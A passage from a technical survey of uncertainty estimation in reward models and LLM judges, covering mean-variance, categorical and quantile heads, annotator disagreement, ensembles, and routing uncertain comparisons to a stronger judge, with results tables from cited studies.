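where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each response's mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the fraction is 1/1 and the probability is 84%. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the fraction is 2/2 and the probability is still 84%. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone therefore cannot fix the size of a predicted variance.

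Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how rewards are shifted or scaled from one prompt to another. A model could add 10 to every reward on medical questions, or double every mean and standard deviation on legal ones, and predict exactly the same choices. This makes the problem worse for deferral, because a rule that flags any answer with a standard deviation above 2 compares spreads across prompts. Extreme rescaling is unlikely in practice because the network shares its weights across prompts, but how prompts rank by spread still depends on how the network generalises, which can't be checked against the raters' choices.

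Most datasets also have too few answers per prompt. Two answers have two means and two variances, but the raters' choices supply only one probability. Four answers have eight unknowns and six possible pairs. Comparisons can't recover two of the unknowns, the zero point and the scale. Determining the other six requires at least four answers to the same prompt, with every pair compared many times.

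When a categorical reward head is trained on comparisons, its loss uses only the order of the bins, so training does not determine the bin values that its variance depends on. Relabelling five bins from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 would change the means and variances enormously but leave every predicted preference the same. Ranking answers by a low quantile would also give the same result, because the values stay in the same order, which is a reason to prefer quantiles to variance for this kind of head.

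Both versions also assume that the two scores vary independently, although the same person judges both answers. Suppose half the raters are strict and would give answer A a 1 and answer B a 2, while the other half are generous and would give them a 4 and a 5. Everyone prefers B, but independent draws from the correct distributions would favor B only 75% of the time. Training on the unanimous choices therefore pushes the head away from the correct distributions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this by learning a set of reward functions, each with a coherent viewpoint. The share of functions that prefer an answer should match the share of raters who do. In this example, a strict function and a generous function would both prefer B.

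### Fixing the scale with anchors

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two yes-or-no labels about individual answers: whether the answer clears a low quality threshold $\tau_1$, and whether it clears a higher one, $\tau_2$. If the probabilities of clearing them are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

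If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has $z$ values of 1 and 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it clears the first threshold 69% of the time instead, $z_1$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2, but the mean is still 1. The thresholds set the zero point and unit of the scale, which comparisons alone do not. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses similar coarse quality labels to train a categorical head.

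On simulated data, the anchored model recovered the true means and variances, but models trained only on preferences did not. On real data, it was usually more accurate. After training on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, a 3-billion-parameter anchored model picked the better answer in 79.9% to 83.8% of pairs on the RewardBench benchmark, depending on the source of the anchors. The Bradley-Terry model scored 79.4% and the plain mean-variance model 78.7%. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, a Bradley-Terry model trained on another dataset, MultiPref, scored 59.3%, while the anchored model with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%.

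The source of the anchor labels is the weak point. Preference datasets rarely include them, so Fang and colleagues scored each answer once with another reward model or a language-model judge, and set the low and high thresholds at two percentiles of those scores. If the judge gives the contested answer a middling score, the answer is labelled as above the low threshold and below the high one. Those labels favour a narrow distribution between the thresholds, even though the raters split between the extremes. The anchors give the variance a definite scale, but that scale depends partly on the judge. A developer who wants the variance to reflect human disagreement should collect anchor labels from several people per answer.

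### Noise, conviction or indifference?

Even a well-measured split can have several causes. Raters who divide evenly between two answers may be choosing almost at random, may hold firm but opposite preferences, or may have no preference and pick one only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of forced choices can distinguish these cases without a record of who made each choice.

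Asking the same people again separates firm disagreement from the rest. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their average choice, with choices coded as +1 and −1. For a firm even split, $D_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.5 and $D_{\text{same}}$ is 0, so $\tau$ is 1. For random choices both are 0.5, so $\tau$ is 0. Forced choices between equally good answers look the same as random ones, and only an option to abstain or declare a tie identifies them.

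Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different action for each cause of spread, which means averaging out noise, personalising where people firmly differ, and asking for more information or abstaining where many raters have no strict preference. In their simulations, only data with both repeated questions and an abstain option led reliably to the right action. Collecting such data for every prompt would be expensive. Their guarantee requires more than 15,000 repeated pairs of labels to classify one question correctly with 95% confidence when its true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. In practice a developer would have to collect repeats on a sample of prompts and rely on the model to generalise. A DPL head trained on ordinary comparisons has neither repeats nor an abstain option to learn from, so it treats both momentary mistakes and firm convictions as hidden context.

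### Models trained on ratings

Ratings avoid the scale problem because every prompt uses the same rating scale. But they reintroduce the differences between strict and generous raters, whose scores for answer A above have a variance of 2.25 even though all the raters agree on which answer is better. The meaning of the spread also depends on whether the training data keep the individual ratings.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a model called URM on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. The model's head outputs a mean and a variance for each attribute. They tried two losses. The first is the squared distance between the rating and a score drawn at random from the predicted distribution. As with the evidential heads that Bengs and colleagues studied, this loss is lowest when the predicted variance is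 zero. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the rating, which is lowest when the predicted variance matches the actual variance of the ratings. Lou and colleagues found that the version trained with the first loss scored better on RewardBench (92.9 against 91.7), but the version trained with the second gave better uncertainty estimates, and they used that version for the uncertainty tests.

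Lou and colleagues tested URM's uncertainty in two ways. First, they used arithmetic problems to stand in for unfamiliar inputs. URM predicted much larger variances on these problems than on familiar prompts, and three separately trained URMs disagreed more. Second, on 2,000 held-out prompts, URM was more accurate where its variance was low. Both results are useful, but neither concerns disagreement among raters, which the variance was designed to capture. The larger variance on arithmetic problems suggests that the variance also includes epistemic uncertainty, though arithmetic is only one kind of unfamiliar input.

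URM probably had little chance to learn about annotator disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diverging Preferences* that HelpSteer2 had previously been released only with combined ratings, and without the examples where annotators disagreed most. If a dataset averages five 1s and five 5s into a 3, an ideal head learns to predict a 3 with no spread.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes. The model then takes a weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles, using weights that a second network sets according to the prompt. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute.

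Adding the attributes' quantiles can hide conflicts that an overseer would want to see. Suppose an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two are weighted equally. Every quantile of the weighted sum is then 0.5, so the combined distribution has no spread. A mixture of the two distributions would instead put half its probability on 0 and half on 1. DPL gave jailbroken answers wide distributions because their helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and adding quantiles would hide that conflict.

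Dorka tested the distribution by training one chatbot on the average reward and another on a score that weighs low rewards more heavily. The second chatbot scored higher in the bottom quantiles and about the same on average. But the same reward model was used for both training and scoring, so the test could not show whether people would find fewer bad answers. Dorka did not compare the quantiles with repeated human ratings, and left training on raw, conflicting labels to future work.

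### Does spread find the answers people disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Annotators had diverging preferences on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. Among the cases the researchers examined by hand, annotator error explained a minority, response length was a factor in about 40%, and unclear prompts were a factor in about 20%.

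They then trained several 8-billion-parameter reward models and measured how well each could pick out the pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. The scalar model's uncertainty score was based on how close the two rewards were. The mean-variance models combined that closeness with the predicted standard deviations. The categorical model had five bins, one per rating, and its score was the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 5. That product is 0.25 for the contested answer at the start of this section and 0 for the one that everyone rates 3.

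| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Mean-variance, DPL's loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean-variance, graded preferences | 0.615 | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Categorical, individual ratings | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The scalar models did slightly worse than chance, and training them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. The better mean-variance model was trained on graded preferences with fixed cut-offs, where a difference in reward below 0.5 counts as a tie and one above 1.5 counts as a strong preference. These cut-offs also fix the scale of the rewards, since doubling every mean and standard deviation would change the predicted number of ties. The categorical head did best, but it also had the most informative labels, so the table does not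 show how much the bins contributed.

An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested, meaning they have strong preferences on both sides. If the scores of contested and other pairs followed bell curves of equal width, about 30% of the highest-scoring tenth of pairs would be contested, twice the rate from picking pairs at random.

A more flexible head has given similar results. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a head that turns random noise into a reward step by step, so that repeated runs give a distribution of any shape. They compared its output with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones (a Wasserstein distance of 0.80) than was a single average distribution applied to every answer (1.03). For correctness, the model did better than the average distribution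 on that measure but worse on two others.

The head predicted separate clusters of ratings for 37.6% of answers on which raters differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. It therefore predicted clusters more often when raters disagreed more, but also often predicted them when raters largely agreed. Raters differed by two or more points on 43% of all answers, and these figures imply that they did so on only 53% of answers with predicted clusters. Five bins can represent any distribution of ratings on a five-point scale, although Wang and colleagues argue that bins are too coarse for human preferences.

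*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a similar pattern in graded ratings more generally. Predicted variance rose with the variance of human ratings but clustered in the middle, so the models barely distinguished moderate disagreement from strong. Some models that learned the full distribution of ratings ranked items better than models that predicted the variance directly. A model can also match the human variance while getting the majority opinion wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts 80% approval when the true figure is 20%, which has the same variance.

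Some of the apparent error comes from the test data. HelpSteer2 has only three to five annotators per pair. If a population splits evenly between scores of 1 and 5, three raters will all give the same score a quarter of the time, and five raters one time in sixteen. Even a perfect predictor of the population's spread would appear to raise false alarms on answers where the raters happened to agree.

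Zhang and colleagues used the categorical head to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive it predicted the answers of five leading models to be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused. Such conflicts made up only 4% to 5% of the disagreements in their hand-checked samples from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, so the head seems to rate disputes about refusal as more divisive than the more common ones about length and format. The benchmark's language-model judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases, in effect applying a policy on refusals that the benchmark's developers may never have chosen.

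## Which reward-model uncertainty estimates find the cases worth sending on?

A reward model that compares two answers can settle the easy cases itself and send the rest to a human or a stronger judge. An uncertainty estimate is useful for this if sending the cases it flags improves the results more than sending the same number at random. Most studies have tested whether the reward model is wrong more often when it is uncertain, which is an easier test.

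The two can differ, as in the earlier example of the bridge and the coin toss. Sending a pair of answers to a stronger judge gains nothing if people split evenly over it, because the judge will also disagree with a single human label half the time. It helps a great deal if the reward model is unsure because it can't detect an arithmetic slip and the judge can.

### Early results with ensembles

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles that judged summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer. For each member, every comparison was randomly either counted twice or left out, so that the members trained on different data.

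The ensemble was then used to select 4,096 comparisons for training, on the theory that a human label helps most where the members disagree. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels sampled from a model trained on all the human data. This gave them the true probability for every pair, so they could measure the error in the ensemble's prediction. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and this error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at best 0.36 with 42. They took this to mean that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average probabilities were still well calibrated. They suspected the members were too similar because all of them had started from the same pretrained model.

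Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that ensemble disagreement and the entropy of the prediction complement each other when choosing which reasoning steps to label. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons each, with no shared prompts. A language model supplied the "correct" preferences. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The AUROC was 0.670. (This isn't directly comparable with the 0.36, which concerned errors in the probability, not wrong picks.)

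Formenti and colleagues got better results than with disagreement by using a simpler score, how close the ensemble's average prediction was to 50%, which had an AUROC of 0.707. In the most uncertain tenth of comparisons, the error rate was 47.5% by this score and 40.6% by disagreement, against 24.3% overall. A single reward model already provides a version of this score in the gap between its two rewards, so an ensemble is worth training only if it does better than that gap.

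The gap may still be a poor guide to routing, because many cases near 50% are ties that no judge can settle. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the gap between a judge's scores had almost no correlation with the gain from consulting a better source, while the standard deviation of five repeated scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with that gain. Routing by the gap achieved only 5% of the best possible gain.

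### The four methods in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty $u$ of each reward $r$. The first is an ensemble of 20 small output networks on top of one frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters. These are small sets of trainable weights added to the model's layers, so each member can also change how the model represents an answer. In both, $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' rewards.

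The third method applies 20 random dropout masks just before the last layer of a chatbot trained directly on preferences. Such a chatbot has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable the training has made an answer. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which resembles the Bayesian output layer described earlier:

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

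Here $z$ holds the features of the new answer, $z^+$ and $z^-$ hold those of the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Swapping the two answers in a training pair leaves $H$ unchanged, so for a fixed set of features, this $u$ doesn't depend on which answers people preferred or how often they disagreed. It measures only how well the training pairs cover the features of the new answer.

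Rewards can vary widely across an ensemble of reward heads even when the heads agree on every preference, because adding a constant to all of one head's rewards doesn't change its preferences. Suppose one head scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both heads score the first answer 1 point higher, yet the standard deviation for each answer is 7.1. To address this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

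### Confident and right, confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* gives each reward $r$ an interval, $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\beta$ is a fixed multiplier. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs with a confident and correct prediction, and the confident-false rate is the share with a confident but wrong one.

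Suppose a model picks the better answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs. It is confident on 480 of the pairs it gets right and 40 of the pairs it gets wrong, which are 48% and 4% of all pairs. If a developer sends the 480 pairs on which the model is not confident to a reviewer, the error rate on the remaining 520 is 7.7%, compared with 20% for the whole set. The two rates give one point on a risk-coverage curve, at 52% coverage and 7.7% risk.

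*RewardUQ* combines the confident-true rate (CT), the confident-false rate (CF) and the accuracy $w$ into a ranking score:

$$\frac{\text{CT}}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

The model in the example scores 0.57 − 0.11 = 0.46.

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They started either from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which were Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested those only up to 4 billion parameters.

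The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. From a general-purpose model, the two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than the two that adjust it, but they improved a great deal when starting from a reward model. This makes sense because these methods can measure familiarity only with the model's existing features, and features learned for predicting text may not separate good answers from bad ones. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

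The ranking score is less informative than the two rates because it depends heavily on accuracy. A model with no uncertainty estimate counts as confident on every pair, and it scores 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. Starting from a reward model also raised accuracy, which probably explains some of its advantage in the ranking, although the confident-true rate improved too.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only the gap between the rewards. Two intervals don't overlap when the gap exceeds $\beta$ times the sum of the two uncertainties. If every answer had the same uncertainty $u$, this rule would be a threshold on the gap. The results don't show how much better the four methods do than such a threshold. The multiplier $\beta$ also differed between methods (2 for the small heads and dropout, 0.5 for the Bayesian head), so some differences in the results may reflect the width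 of the intervals rather than how well the methods rank cases.

Calibration was good in most settings, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10. The calibration error of the interval bounds was usually below 0.04, but this measure only penalises intervals that are too narrow, so a model could score perfectly by giving very wide ones.

*RewardUQ* mentions mean-variance heads only as related work. It does not test categorical heads, or whether sending on low-confidence pairs improves the final decisions. It assumes that each answer has one true reward and that all the randomness lies in people's choices. Under that assumption, a spread of rewards for one answer can only reflect uncertainty about its true reward, not disagreement among raters, as when half love the answer and half hate it.

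### A router that measures unfamiliarity

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. An 8-billion-parameter preference model reads two answers together and picks one. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

The uncertainty comes from a Gaussian-process layer, which replaces the usual output layer. The language model turns each pair into a list of numbers, $h$, and the layer converts $h$ into 4,096 features using fixed random weights $W$ and $b$:

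$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{4096}}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

If two pairs have nearly the same $h$, the product of their feature lists is close to 1. If they are far apart, it is close to 0. A weighted sum of the features gives a logit $g$, which is positive if the model prefers the first answer. After training, one more pass through the data computes a matrix $\Sigma$ that records which features the training pairs covered:

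$$\Sigma^{-1} = 0.001\,I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + 10\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted preference on training pair $i$. The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 for a pair that resembles many training pairs and higher for a less familiar pair. The final probability is $\sigma(g/u)$. If the logit $g$ is 1.1, the probability is 75% when $u$ is 1 and 69% when $u$ is 1.4, so unfamiliarity moves the prediction towards 50% but never changes which response is preferred.

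Disagreement among people mostly affects $g$. If people split evenly over a familiar kind of pair, $g$ is near 0 and $u$ stays near 1. The router does not use $g$, so it does not send such a pair to the judge. Xu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a judge can do little about real differences in preference. A pair with $g = 3$ and $u = 1.5$ does go to the judge, even though the predicted preference is 88%. A rule that sent on the pairs with predictions closest to 50% would send the first pair and keep the second.

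The separation isn't perfect, because a training pair with a predicted preference of 50% adds 0.25 to the sum, while one at 95% adds only 0.05. A region of clear-cut training pairs can therefore look less familiar than an equally well covered region of near-ties. Xu and colleagues also limit how much the last block of the language model can stretch distances, but their output layer, like other Bayesian output layers, still doesn't capture whatever the features leave out.

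### Do the routed calls help more than random ones?

Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 human comparisons. The new layer reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model. On both, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

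| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
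| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Dividing each gain by the share of pairs sent to the judge gives an estimate of how much more accurate the judge was than the reward model on those pairs. The estimate is rough because the benchmarks average over categories of different sizes. On RewardBench, the judge was 5 points more accurate overall but about 21 points more accurate on the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs. On RM-Bench, it was 20 points more accurate overall and about 32 points more accurate on the most uncertain 44.1%. This is stronger evidence for the uncertainty score than an AUROC would be, because the deferral rule depends on the difference between the judge's error rate and the reward model's.

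RewardBench's safety questions were an exception, because routing by uncertainty did worse there than routing at random. With 42.5% of pairs sent on, accuracy was 90.0% by uncertainty and 91.6% at random. The reward model may have made some of its safety errors on pairs that looked familiar, and this score is not designed to catch those errors. On RM-Bench's safety questions, routing by uncertainty did better than random, with 92.7% accuracy against 91.6% when 44.1% of pairs were sent on.

 

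The largest gains came in mathematics and coding. On RM-Bench, accuracy in mathematics rose from 59.5% to 83.5% with 44.1% of all pairs sent, compared with 76.8% for random routing. A simpler rule that sent every mathematics and coding pair to the judge, and no others, would give an average of 85.5%, though perhaps with more calls. Xu and colleagues did not test routing by subject, so part of the score's value may come from picking out subjects where the reward model is weak.

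The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time when pairs are routed by uncertainty. With 24.1% of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds with uncertainty routing and 361 with random routing. Uncertainty routing still needed less time to reach about the same accuracy, taking 245 seconds to reach 89.2%, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The advantage was smaller on RM-Bench, where uncertainty routing reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds. Random routing reached 73.5% in 1,979 seconds and 77.1% in 2,615 seconds.

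Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a chatbot. The router sent about 18% of comparisons to the judge, and the resulting chatbot won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.5% with random routing. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be chance.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found similar gains with newer models. Sending a small judge's least confident cases to a stronger judge beat random routing by 1.5 to 5 points. The AUROC for detecting the small judge's errors ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across benchmarks. On LLMBar, the system came within a point of the strong judge only by sending on 80% of cases. On MT-Bench, the small judge was right 83.0% of the time and the strong one 83.5%, so the best policy was to send nothing on.

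An uncertainty score for the reward model can't show when the judge is no better. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, try to choose the best of several reward models for each pair. They record which models were right on past pairs and train a network to predict which will be right on a new one. A developer could do the same for a reward model and a judge to estimate both error rates in the deferral rule.

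### Quantile heads against ensembles

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares quantile reward heads with ensembles, dropout and evidential heads, all predicting ratings of single answers. In the paper's own method, UARM, the predicted quantiles divide the range of ratings into equally probable intervals. The uncertainty is the width of the narrowest run of neighbouring intervals that is long enough to cover 90% of held-out ratings.

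The table shows the mean squared error on the half of the test answers about which each method was most confident.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Evidential head | 0.557 | 0.403 | 0.098 |
| Quantile head, standard conformal method | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
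| Quantile head, UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The standard quantile method did about as well as the ensemble on HelpSteer, better on UltraFeedback and worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. UARM did best on all three datasets. The evidential head did well on UltraFeedback, so a score can rank cases usefully even if its size has no clear meaning.

Some of these gains come from selecting answers with similar ratings, which are easy to predict. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's squared error was 68% lower than the random half's, but the unexplained share of the variation in ratings fell only from 44% to 37%. For UARM that share was 21%, so more of its gain remains by this measure. Each method also made its own predictions, so the table's results depend on both prediction accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Pan and colleagues did not test routing.

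### How the methods compare

The methods' computing requirements differ widely. The ten separate 2-billion-parameter reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) took up about 90 GB of storage, while ten heads on a shared model need little more storage than a single model. In the table, "none" means that no study discussed here tested the method for routing.

| Method | Uncertainty captured | Extra computation | Evidence that it ranks errors | Evidence of better routing |
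|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Epistemic, except for shared mistakes | A full model per member | AUROC 0.67 (Formenti and colleagues); correlation of at most 0.36 with error (Gleave and Irving) | None |
| Small heads or LoRA adapters | Epistemic, within what the shared model represents | Low for heads, higher for adapters | Mixed; depends on the starting model (*RewardUQ*) | None |
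| Dropout | Sensitivity to missing features | Repeated predictions | Mixed (*RewardUQ*, Pan and colleagues) | None |
| Bayesian linear head | Epistemic, from unfamiliar features | Very low | Best in most settings (*RewardUQ*) | None |
| Gaussian-process layer | Epistemic, from distance to training pairs | One extra pass through the training data | Accuracy falls as uncertainty rises (Xu and colleagues) | 0.2 to 4.8 points better than random (Xu and colleagues) |
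| Closeness to 50%, or a small gap | Both kinds, mixed | None | AUROC 0.71 (Formenti and colleagues) | 1.5 to 5 points better than random (*To Jev or Not to Jev*); 5% of the possible gain (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) |
| Quantile head | Mainly variation in ratings | Very low | Lower error on confident cases (Pan and colleagues) | None |
| Mean-variance head | Mainly variation in ratings | Very low | More accurate where variance is low (Lou and colleagues) | None |
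| Categorical head | Mainly variation in ratings | Very low | None for errors; AUROC 0.65 for contested pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | None |

No published test appears to compare a categorical reward head directly with other uncertainty estimates at ranking errors or routing. Zhang and colleagues measured how well such a head finds pairs on which raters disagree, but a stronger judge may help least on those pairs. A developer could easily extend the experiment by Xu and colleagues by training a categorical head on the same answers. They could then select the same share of pairs for the judge by the head's spread, the reward gap, the Gaussian-process score or at random, and compare the accuracy of the final decisions.

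## Does asking a model for its confidence work better?

A developer who doesn't want to train a head or an ensemble can ask a language model how sure it is. Collecting the replies takes almost no extra compute, and recent training methods have made them much more accurate. Without that training, they are usually less accurate than a small classifier that uses the same model's internal activations.

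### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A developer can measure the confidence of a language model that judges whether a proof is correct in three ways. The first is *verbalized confidence*, a number or interval that the model writes in its reply, such as "80% sure". The second uses token probabilities, which the model assigns to every possible next token just before it writes its verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divides by the total for yes and no, so 0.54 on yes and 0.06 on no gives 0.9. The third is disagreement, which is how much the verdicts vary when the developer runs the judge several times.

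Papers use these names inconsistently. *EpiCaR* (2026) asks a model whether its own answer is correct and calls the normalised probability of "yes" verbalized confidence, although the model never writes a number.

Judges' votes and their token probabilities can give opposite results. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) computes two entropies for a panel of judges, one from their votes and one from their averaged token probabilities. If every judge gives answer A a 55% chance of being better, the vote is unanimous and its entropy is 0, but the entropy of the averaged probabilities is close to its maximum. Token probabilities are more informative here, but they aren't always available. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) notes that a developer must record them while the model generates its rating, that commercial interfaces may restrict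 them, and that their scale differs between models.

### Score tokens as a categorical head

If a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, the probabilities of its rating tokens form a categorical reward head. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) applies a softmax to the logits of the rating tokens alone, which is the formula for a head with one bin per rating. But a categorical reward head is trained on ratings, and an ideal one reproduces their spread. The judge's probabilities come from predicting text and from later training as an assistant, so their spread need not reflect how often raters disagree or how often the judge is wrong.

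The distribution can still improve the judge's choices. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, a second set of human preferences. In 92 of 120 cases, the mean of the judgment distribution agreed with people more often than the single most likely judgment. Most of this improvement may come from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the right answer had the higher mean in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties adds about 6.7 points of accuracy, out of a total gain of 7.1.

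As with C51, almost all the benefit came from the mean rather than the spread. Wang and colleagues subtracted a measure of downside risk from each mean, so that an answer with some chance of a very low score ranked lower. When GPT-4o and Llama scored answers without written reasoning, this changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

Written reasoning narrows the distribution of a judge's scores. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale of 0 to 1. But the judge may be no surer overall. Suppose half of its possible lines of reasoning lead to a score of 3 and half to a score of 8. After any one of them, nearly all the probability is on one score, and only repeated runs would reveal the other. As in an ensemble, the total variance is made up of variance within runs and variance between runs, and reasoning shifts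 it from within runs to between them. A developer who wants the spread of a reasoning judge's scores should therefore sample the judge several times, or read the distribution before the reasoning starts.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events and found that its answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. They used the spread of its early answers to decide which questions needed the full reasoning, which cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy.

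A language model's distribution over labels is weak evidence about human disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), the rank correlation between model and human entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose models and 0.47 for a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. One would expect this difference if the training targets determine what the spread of a model's distribution means.

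A deferral rule also has to account for more than disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) splits a judge's variance into each annotator's own inconsistency, disagreement between annotators, and the judge's remaining uncertainty about the annotators' average opinion. The paper adds that the best score for deciding when to withhold a judgement differs from the best score for deciding when to buy an expert label, and that neither is entropy.

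### Asking a judge for a probability or an interval

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. To get stated probabilities, Landesberg had the judge write the probability that answer A was better. To get token probabilities, Landesberg had it write only "A" or "B" and then read the probabilities of the two letters. The table compares the average prediction in each range with how often A won.

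| Predicted chance that A is better | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
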